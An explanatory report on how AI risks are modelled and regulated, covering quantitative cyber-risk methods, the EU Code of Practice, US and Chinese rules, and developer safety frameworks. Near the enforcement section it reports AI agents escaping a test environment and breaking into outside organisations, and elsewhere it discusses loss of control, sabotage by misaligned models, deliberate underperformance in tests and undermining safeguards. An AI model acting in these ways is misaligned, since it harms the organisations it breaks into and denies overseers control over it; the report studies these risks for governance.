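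An expected value does not show how the harm is spread over time. Fifty thefts of $200,000 every year and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a single $10 billion attack both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, but an insurer or a government would treat them very differently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

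The simple formula also treats the factors as independent, which they probably aren't. If AI makes theft more likely to succeed, more people may attempt it. In their paper on open problems in risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume independence anyway. Estimating every correlation would take a lot of work and might add more uncertainty than it removed.

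### From a scenario to an estimate in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to the cyber study, explains the study's method. It divides the work into six steps, beginning with the choice of scenarios.

In the second step, the modellers break each scenario into the four factors and then break the probability of success into a chain of events. Each probability in the chain assumes that the earlier events have already happened:

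P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose an extortionist has a 25% chance of getting into a company's network. Once inside, they have a 50% chance of running malicious software, then an 80% chance of reaching the important computers, and then a 50% chance of locking the files. Multiplying these gives the overall chance of success, 0.05, which is the figure in the table. If AI raises only the chance of getting in, to 35%, the overall chance becomes 0.07. Help with a single step can therefore account for the whole increase in the success rate.

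Sometimes an attacker has two ways to complete a step and can try both. If the two ways are independent and succeed with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − AB. With probabilities of 20% and 10%, the result is 28%.

Deciding how finely to divide the chain is hard. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of one AI ability, but a detailed chain leaves out routes that an expert might have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different attacks when estimating different steps, so the combined result may describe an attack that could not happen. The modellers stop dividing when they think an expert could estimate each step. For simplicity, they treat each step as either a success or a failure and assign no probability to routes outside the model.

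The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. The cyber team used incident reports, government and company statistics, and case studies, mostly from before attackers commonly used AI. An expert then reviewed each model. To check whether reviewers would catch errors, the team gave one of them 12 probabilities. They had deliberately falsified three of these, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one test of one person. Reviewers who see a finished set of numbers may still shift their own estimates towards it, as the team warns.

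In the fourth step, the modellers choose measurements that indicate how much an AI model could help. The team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because the more informative methods, controlled trials and expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, are expensive and go out of date with each new AI model. It considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, so the team had to use performance on technical tasks to infer how much AI would help with a phishing message.

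The fifth step links the benchmark results to the factors. For a given task, experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves it and any easier task but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI model would be to develop a certain type of malware. For each factor, they repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The modellers join the answers into a curve, which they can use to convert a new AI model's benchmark score into a new value for the factor without consulting the experts again.

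Collecting these estimates is laborious. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, had ten factors and five tasks, so each of the nine cybersecurity experts had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. In the sixth step, the modellers fit a probability distribution to each estimate. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the damage from an attack they use the PERT distribution. If its minimum is a, its most likely value m and its maximum b, then:

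mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the damage is most likely to be $200,000 but could be as low as $100,000 or as high as $900,000, the mean is $300,000. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the best guess, so multiplying best guesses would give too low a figure.

The modellers then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. On each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual harm. Taking all the values from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to estimate high or low. The results show a range of possible harms and how plausible each one is.

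That range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

### What the nine cyber models found

The cyber team compared attackers without AI with attackers who had full access to the best AI systems of October 2025. AI raised the expected harm in seven scenarios, and the largest relative increase was in the one where amateurs send fraudulent messages. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

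The researchers also modelled an AI system that could solve even the hardest of the selected benchmark tasks, and the expected harm was again considerably higher. This estimate may now be more relevant than the main comparison, which covers systems that are more than a year old.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues suggest that the shape of the ranges could also explain the decreases. The baseline estimates often had a long upper tail, while the simulated experts tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges. For example, the damage estimate with a mean of $300,000 has a best guess of $200,000. If a simulated expert keeps that best guess but gives a range of $150,000 to $250,000,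 the mean drops to $200,000. Expected harm then appears to fall by a third, even though the most likely damage has not changed. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI was holding these attackers back.

The simulated experts may also have made some of the increases too small. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. However, the models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, and they leave out any new defences that companies might adopt. Both choices probably push the estimates up, and it is unclear whether the errors cancel out.

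Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step in an attack AI helps with most. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper gives a reason why comparisons can hold even when the numbers are inaccurate. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they would prevent, and a company choosing between those safeguards needs only the ranking.

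### Testing whether a risk has crossed a threshold

Some decisions depend on the level of risk. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how an AI company could use a similar threshold. The company estimates the risk, and if the estimate is above the threshold, it adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. It could also set several thresholds, each triggering different measures.

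*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks for the comparison. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has several possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. The cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but only to turn estimates about a single attack into a sum of money. In this proposal, the nodes describe the wider situation, including what AI can do, how attackers behave and how good the defences are. The last node is the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

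A network with invented figures and only two nodes is enough to show how this works. The first node is whether an AI model can write expert-level malware, and the assessors start with a probability of 30%. If it can, they put the chance of intolerable risk at 40%. If it can't, they put it at 5%. The overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155

The AI model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable models pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is capable rises from 30% to about 79%, and the chance of intolerable risk rises from 15.5% to about 33%. Assessors can also reason backwards from risk to capability. If they had learned before the test that the risk was intolerable, they would have put the probability that the model was capable at 77%.

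A network like this can be updated in minutes with a new test result or incident report, and it shows which piece of evidence changed the answer. It can also include defences, which the nine cyber models left out. It is less helpful for estimating how much money an attack would cost or deciding which step of the attack to block.

The labels on the last node resemble those in a risk matrix, but each has a probability. Somebody still has to define "intolerable" and decide whether a 33% chance of it is enough to delay a release. Jackson and colleagues accept that statistics can't settle the definition and that society has to decide it.

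The probability tables also grow quickly. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it is a poor fit for contests in which attackers and defenders respond to each other. Because no record exists of intolerable AI risks, assessors cannot check the network against past cases in the usual way, but they can check whether it fits known patterns of attack and whether it would have predicted recent incidents.

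### Baselines, added risk and total risk

In the invented theft example, the total risk with AI is $27.7 million a year, of which AI adds $17.7 million. The added risk is the better measure of AI's contribution. The total is the risk victims face and the figure to compare with a limit on the harm society will accept.

Ratios can mislead when the reader doesn't know the baseline. If AI raises the annual chance of a disaster from one in ten million to three in ten million, the risk triples but is still tiny. If AI adds 1% to the losses from a type of crime that already costs $100 billion a year, the increase sounds trivial but comes to $1 billion a year.

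The choice of baseline can also mislead. Many companies compare a new AI model with those already available, not with a world without AI, and Jackson and colleagues object that this can gradually make a dangerous level of risk seem normal. If each new model adds 20% to the harm its predecessor made possible, each increase looks modest, but after five releases the harm is about 2.5 times what it was at the start. A company might fairly reply that withholding its model would achieve little if criminals could use a competitor's, but this doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. An assessor can report both comparisons to show what one release changes and how large the total risk is.

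Some scenarios have no usable baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of inexperienced hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it cannot produce a realistic estimate. The modellers would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have a similar problem, since they could not happen without AI.

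Even for ordinary crimes, the no-AI baseline is becoming harder to observe because attackers are building AI into their routine work. Jackson and colleagues expect that assessors may eventually have to recruit people and measure their performance with and without AI. Such a trial can measure how AI affects skill, but probably not how many people would decide to become criminals.

### How bad is catastrophic?

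Rating magnitude requires a separate judgement. Two assessors can agree on how likely an event is and how many people it would kill, and still disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk numerically. Jackson and colleagues summarise the definition as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI, which develops the Grok models, uses a similar threshold in its safety framework. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a far higher threshold. Its survey of 272 experts defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

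| Source | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI | More than 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would be a catastrophe under the definition in California's SB 53 but only "severe" under the survey's. Using the survey's probability of catastrophe as the probability of an event covered by SB 53 would therefore give too low a figure.

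The last column shows how many dollars of damage each source puts on the same level as one death. California's figure is 200 times the survey's. Neither source wrote its thresholds as an exchange rate, so it would be unfair to say that the survey's researchers value a life at $100,000. But an event can reach the same category through either deaths or financial damage, so anyone who uses the category treats the two thresholds as equally bad. A respondent thinking about money may have a much milder event in mind than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that respondents may have focused on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify.

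The survey's scale also uses descriptions for harms that have no obvious unit, such as damage to privacy and democratic norms. One description at the catastrophic level is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which the researchers concede may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Respondents found harm to AI systems themselves even harder to rate. The instructions told them to adapt the scale for human and civil rights, and several said that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of how important the risk was.

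Measuring harm only in dollars, as the cyber team did, works reasonably well for ransomware. But when the abusive partner learns of the plan to leave, the financial loss might be close to zero. An assessor could invent a dollar value for the victim's safety and privacy, but the ranking would then depend heavily on that value.

It is probably better to report deaths, financial losses and damage to rights separately for each scenario. But separate figures do not produce a single ranking, so a company that can afford only one safeguard still has to decide whether preventing $5 million of fraud matters more than protecting 200 people from being tracked by violent partners.

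## What laws and standards require assessors to consider

Several laws and official standards name outcomes that developers of advanced AI models must or should assess. The European Union's rules also cover how to turn those outcomes into scenarios and estimates. The laws and standards differ a lot in which harms they name, and they leave much of the judgement to companies.

### The European Code of Practice

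The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

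The chapter applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters assumed this would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. These conditions exclude many harms before anyone writes a scenario. For example, the office worker's mistake probably fails the first condition, because an old chatbot can produce a wrong notice period in wording as confident as a new one's.

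### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Whatever else a company finds, the Code requires it to assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model enables an attack or an accident, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to acquire a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
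- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Two of the four entries clearly extend beyond misuse. The CBRN entry includes accidents, so it covers careless researchers as well as terrorists, and a model can escape human control without a malicious user. The other two mostly concern deliberate attacks.

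The wording also limits what the entries cover. The fraudster with a list of bank customers isn't carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack, and a few thousand customers may not be a "large population". An assessor could leave this fraud out of all four categories without misreading any of them. The Code could then cover it only through its second route.

### The search for other risks

The second route is an open-ended search. The company first compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and "non-human welfare". The company must also consider past incidents, near misses, evidence about similar models and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that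 supervises these companies.

It then examines the nature and sources of each risk. The Code lists 37 possible sources in three groups:

- **Capabilities** are what the model can do. The 14 entries include hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and recognising that it is being tested.
- **Propensities** are what the model tends to do. The ten entries include making things up, discriminating and resisting changes to its goals.
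- **Affordances and other sources** are features of the model's configuration and surroundings. The 13 entries include access to tools, the number of users and the ease with which someone can remove the safeguards.

The last entry in the third group is "inappropriate use of the model", such as using it for a task that does not match its abilities. The search therefore covers careless use, even though it has no heading of its own among the specified risks.

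Finally, the company decides which of the listed risks are systemic. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about this. In the case of the lonely teenager, public mental health is one of the examples, and a large number of users makes the risk greater. But people can also become attached to older and weaker chatbots. One assessor might conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it without having to write a scenario. Another might argue that a more capable model holds a teenager's attention better and keep the risk, which would require a scenario.

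### Writing, modelling and estimating scenarios

The Code requires scenarios in a single sentence, which says the company must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario as one in which the risk might materialise. The Code sets no minimum number and does not require a named actor, a target or a path to harm.

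Yet later duties depend heavily on the scenarios the company writes. When evaluators test a model, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenario could. Suppose one company's biological misuse scenario involves a lone student, and another's involves a well-funded group with its own machine-learning engineers. The second company must test much more thoroughly, perhaps by retraining the model to remove its refusals. Assuming a less capable actor can therefore lead to a weaker test, and the result may then seem to confirm that the risk is low.

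A company need not commission outside evaluations for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed a full assessment. To claim this, it must show, among other things, that it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. Because almost anything fits a vague scenario, a company that wrote vague original scenarios will find this easier to show.

The company must next model each risk by working out the pathways through which it might materialise. It must build on its scenarios and use methods that are at least "state of the art". It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

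The estimate may be a probability distribution, a matrix, a score or another "adequate" format, and it may be numerical or purely verbal. One of the Code's examples is a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The Code therefore allows the risk matrices that Cox criticised as a format for the estimate.

A company does not have to base its decision to release a model on an estimate of risk, even a careful one. For the four specified risks, companies must define tiers based on what the model can do, such as guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, and may add risk estimates to these tiers. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. For most of these risks, hardly anyone has the records needed to judge that accuracy.

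### What "state of the art" leaves open

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers therefore have to do better than their industry's accepted methods, but the definition doesn't specify a method or a test for deciding which research is at the forefront.

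Murray and colleagues model cyber risks using chains of probabilities, expert estimates and simulations. The AI Office might argue that a company which only diagrams an attack has fallen behind the state of the art. The company could reply that the Code accepts verbal estimates, and that Murray and colleagues themselves advise against relying on their exact numbers. Both arguments are reasonable. The disagreement would also be about effort, because a diagram may take one analyst a few days, while a quantitative model may need a panel of experts.

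There is a good reason to leave the term open. Murray and colleagues modelled the AI systems of October 2025, three months after the Code appeared, so a fixed list of approved methods would have been out of date almost at once. But the need for flexible methods does not explain why the Code omits more basic requirements. It could have required every scenario to state an actor, a path and a harm, or required companies to report how far their experts disagreed, without prescribing a particular model.

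Companies that rely on a method as best practice or state of the art must record why they chose it and give that record to the AI Office on request. This should discourage the weakest choices. It also means that companies and the regulator will probably work out what counts as best practice or state of the art through exchanges, most of which outsiders will not see.

### Who has to judge

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of work in the field. For most risks and methods, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for an evaluation.

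Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they have found nobody qualified. To use the second exception, a company must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

These rules cover model evaluations, but the Code has no matching rules for the people who compile the list of risks, write the scenarios or estimate the probabilities. The Code suggests expert panels as one way to gather background information, alongside web searches, literature reviews and public consultations, but requires none of these. A policy manager may therefore decide which biological attack the laboratory-knowledge test is about, even when a virologist with a doctorate runs the test.

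The company sends the AI Office a report on how it identified its risks, including its assumptions about use and its estimates. The public receives at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details. Limiting publication makes sense for a biological scenario, which someone could use as a plan, but it also prevents outside specialists from pointing out scenarios the company missed.

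### Guidance and enforcement by late 2026

The companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office in a taskforce. In March 2026 its agenda included forecasts and harmful manipulation. Signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how companies can use data on what people do with a model after release to improve their risk assessments. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers going further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.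 This limits one way of choosing a convenient baseline, but it doesn't settle how many scenarios are enough or which modelling methods count as state of the art.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, it prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient.

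Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests soon afterwards, on 24 August, and that companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions. His firm represents AI providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic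 replies as probes loom* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test, and in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), legal experts express similar doubts about the EU's powers. The Code is clearer, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. An assessor who starts every scenario with a customer and a finished product would still miss these incidents, because the only users were the company's own testers.

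Direct evaluation may be the regulator's most useful power for checking a company's judgement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can test a model, and appoint experts from the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts to do so, if the company's information is inadequate or the panel raises an alert about a systemic risk. Those experts could investigate a scenario that the company left out.

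### American and Chinese lists

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, has published voluntary guidance instead. Its two main texts on the subject have almost opposite scopes.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 names 12 risks, including CBRN information but also false statements, privacy, bias, environmental damage and intellectual property. One category, "human-AI configuration", covers people who rely too much on a system or become emotionally entangled with it, which would include both the office worker and the lonely teenager. The Profile does not rank the risks, so it gives a company with a limited budget little help in deciding where to begin.

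*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes the teenager and the office worker, who mean no harm. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The draft advises developers to keep a list of "threat profiles", which pair a type of attacker with a harm, and to estimate a future model's abilities before they build it. This is closer to a scenario method than anything in the Profile.

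State laws are narrower but binding. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Besides its threshold for deaths and damage, the law limits the term to incidents in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
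- evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm must also come from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to ten serious injuries a day would injure far more than 50 people in a year, but no single incident would come near that threshold. Developers choose their own capability thresholds and methods, and the law does not require them to estimate a probability.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely. The version the legislature first passed had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not list evasion of control as a separate route to harm. Under that version, developers would have had to assess somewhat different events in each state, even though lawmakers in both states had much the same concerns.

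China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers flaws in models and data, harms from their use and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include weapons knowledge, loss of control, disruption to employment and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already agree with. The revised version adds dependence on human-like chatbots. The framework is guidance, not law, and it addresses developers, service providers and users.

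| Text | Outcomes named | Unintended but non-malicious use | Who must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the company finds | Partly: accidents and loss of control are specified, and the search can find others | The company, with external evaluators for most model tests. The AI Office can check. |
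| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | 12 risks, from CBRN information to bias and over-reliance | Yes | The organisation that builds or uses the system, voluntarily |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Serious harms from deliberate misuse | No | The developer, voluntarily |
| California SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without oversight, evasion of control | Only if the model itself acts in one of these ways | The large developer, which must describe its use of outside assessors |
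| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The large developer |
| China's framework | Technical flaws, harmful uses and social effects, including dependence and lost jobs | Yes | Developers, service providers and users, as guidance |

All of these lists include CBRN weapons or the knowledge to make them in some form, although the second NIST draft treats them as a type of misuse. The lists differ much more on everyday harms. This may reflect differences in purpose more than in evidence, since there is little reason for a law about catastrophes to cover everyday harms such as loneliness.

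### The argument over fixed lists

Supporters of a fixed list want to guarantee that every company considers a minimum set of risks. Without a list, a company could search sincerely, fail to think of biological weapons and still have followed the procedure. A list also lets outside evaluators prepare tests in advance and helps a small regulator, which cannot study every possible harm from every model. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, a modest number for supervising the world's most powerful technology companies.

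Requiring every company to report on cyber offence also helps readers compare how seriously companies take it, but only to a limited extent, because each company still writes its own scenarios and sets its own tiers. If two companies report "acceptable" cyber risk, one may have assessed attacks by a teenager and the other attacks by a foreign intelligence service. To make their reports comparable, companies would need to assess at least a few common scenarios.

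Critics of fixed lists worry most that companies will neglect risks that aren't listed. Staff and money tend to go to risks that carry a firm legal duty, and other risks compete for what is left. The Code reinforces this a little by requiring measurable tiers for the four specified risks but letting companies use other criteria for the rest if tiers are unsuitable. A list can also become outdated, and the people who wrote it may all have overlooked the same risks.

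Defenders reply that a list is a minimum, and that the Code obliges companies to look further. They can add that other laws, such as those on data protection and employment, already deal with many everyday harms. To keep the list from becoming outdated, the drafters recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. But two years is a long time in AI, and emergency updates depend on someone noticing the new danger first.

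The critics have a stronger answer on the duty to look for further risks. A company that finds an additional systemic risk must write scenarios for it, model it and justify accepting it, so it has an incentive to find none. But this is also an argument against relying on an open search alone, because companies would then have the same incentive not to find risks from biological weapons.

A short compulsory list combined with a search seems better than either alone, as long as somebody checks the search. An easy check would be to make companies list the risks they considered and rejected, with a reason for each. The AI Office could then see whether a company had judged the risk to lonely teenagers not to be systemic or had never considered it. The Code requires companies to describe their search process but does not expressly require them to list rejected risks.

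## Which outcomes developers choose to evaluate

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the severe harms they test their most advanced models for and how they will respond to the results. Most frameworks include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. California requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds, so these documents are fairly direct evidence of companies' own choices.

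### Four frameworks compared

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend and might sabotage the work of people who rely on them. The fourth concerns AI that automates research.

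OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1, and Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | What it assesses | Rule for including an item | Magnitude | Part played by experts |
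|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Each risk report states its criteria and covers at least these four | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For new weapons, events at least as bad as COVID-19 | In-house specialists assess the risks and draft the reports. Outsiders review some of them. |
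| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | An ability must meet five criteria | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Expert assessments supplement the company's own tests |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | An ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | "Severe harm" | Outside parties help "where required or appropriate" |
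| Meta | Cyberattacks and mass fraud, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | An outcome must meet four criteria | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Workshops of specialists, some from outside the company |

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) cover similar risks: CBRN weapons, hacking, and automated research or advanced autonomy. The companies probably did not choose these risks independently, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

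Some outcomes are missing because they fall below developers' magnitude thresholds. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents, so its policy alone does not show everything the company has to assess.

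Specialists have less control over these lists than how often developers mention them might suggest. At Anthropic, in-house experts write the risk report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Another Anthropic document lists consulting outside experts as one step in identifying risks. Meta holds workshops to find new outcomes and scenarios, then designs tests for them. It acknowledges "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI will develop, but its framework has no procedure for combining those opinions.

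### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI starts with abilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability counts as relevant only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
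3. **Severe.** At least one plausible path leads to harm above the magnitude threshold.
4. **Net new.** Without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the comparison.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it once the outcome has occurred.

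The lonely teenager's scenario fails at least two of these criteria. The harm to one teenager is far below the threshold, and it develops over months in which a parent or doctor could step in. Even if a million teenagers were affected, the last criterion would probably still exclude the scenario. The fraudster's scenario comes a little closer, because cheap personalised writing might make fraud possible on a new scale, but the losses from a few thousand emptied bank accounts would not reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

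OpenAI selects abilities by the magnitude of the harm they could cause and leaves likelihood for later. An ability needs a plausible path to severe harm, and it qualifies whether someone might follow that path once in ten years or once in ten thousand. This is defensible when nobody can estimate the likelihood, but it means that readers can infer little about the size of a risk from its inclusion on the list, and that a common harm of moderate size can't qualify through frequency alone.

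The second criterion is harder to defend because an ability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to test for it, and a company that tracks only what it can measure may overlook it. To address this, OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. It named five: acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself and adapting, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI researches these abilities but doesn't set thresholds that trigger safeguards, as it does for the tracked abilities.

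Hacking is an example of what tracking an ability involves. OpenAI has two thresholds for a tracked ability, "High" and the more serious "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026, based on internal tests of its forthcoming model Astra and on expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. A company that tracks an ability has to assess whether its models reach such a threshold, and being unable to rule this out counts as a finding.

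### Meta's outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta starts with outcomes, reasoning that the events it wants to prevent change less over time than what models can do. It then works backwards to find threat scenarios, which are causal paths that might be sufficient to bring about the outcome. For each scenario, it identifies the abilities a model would need and designs tests of whether the model could "substantially contribute".

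One outcome Meta evaluates is AI finding and exploiting unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or major financial loss. In the matching scenario, a model finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so in much less time or for much less money. Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and moves on to harder tests. A working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, would confirm the rating.

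Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's criteria are similar but list measurability separately. Meta covers it under plausibility, because it counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate. The two companies therefore differ more over which outcomes they list than over what to exclude.

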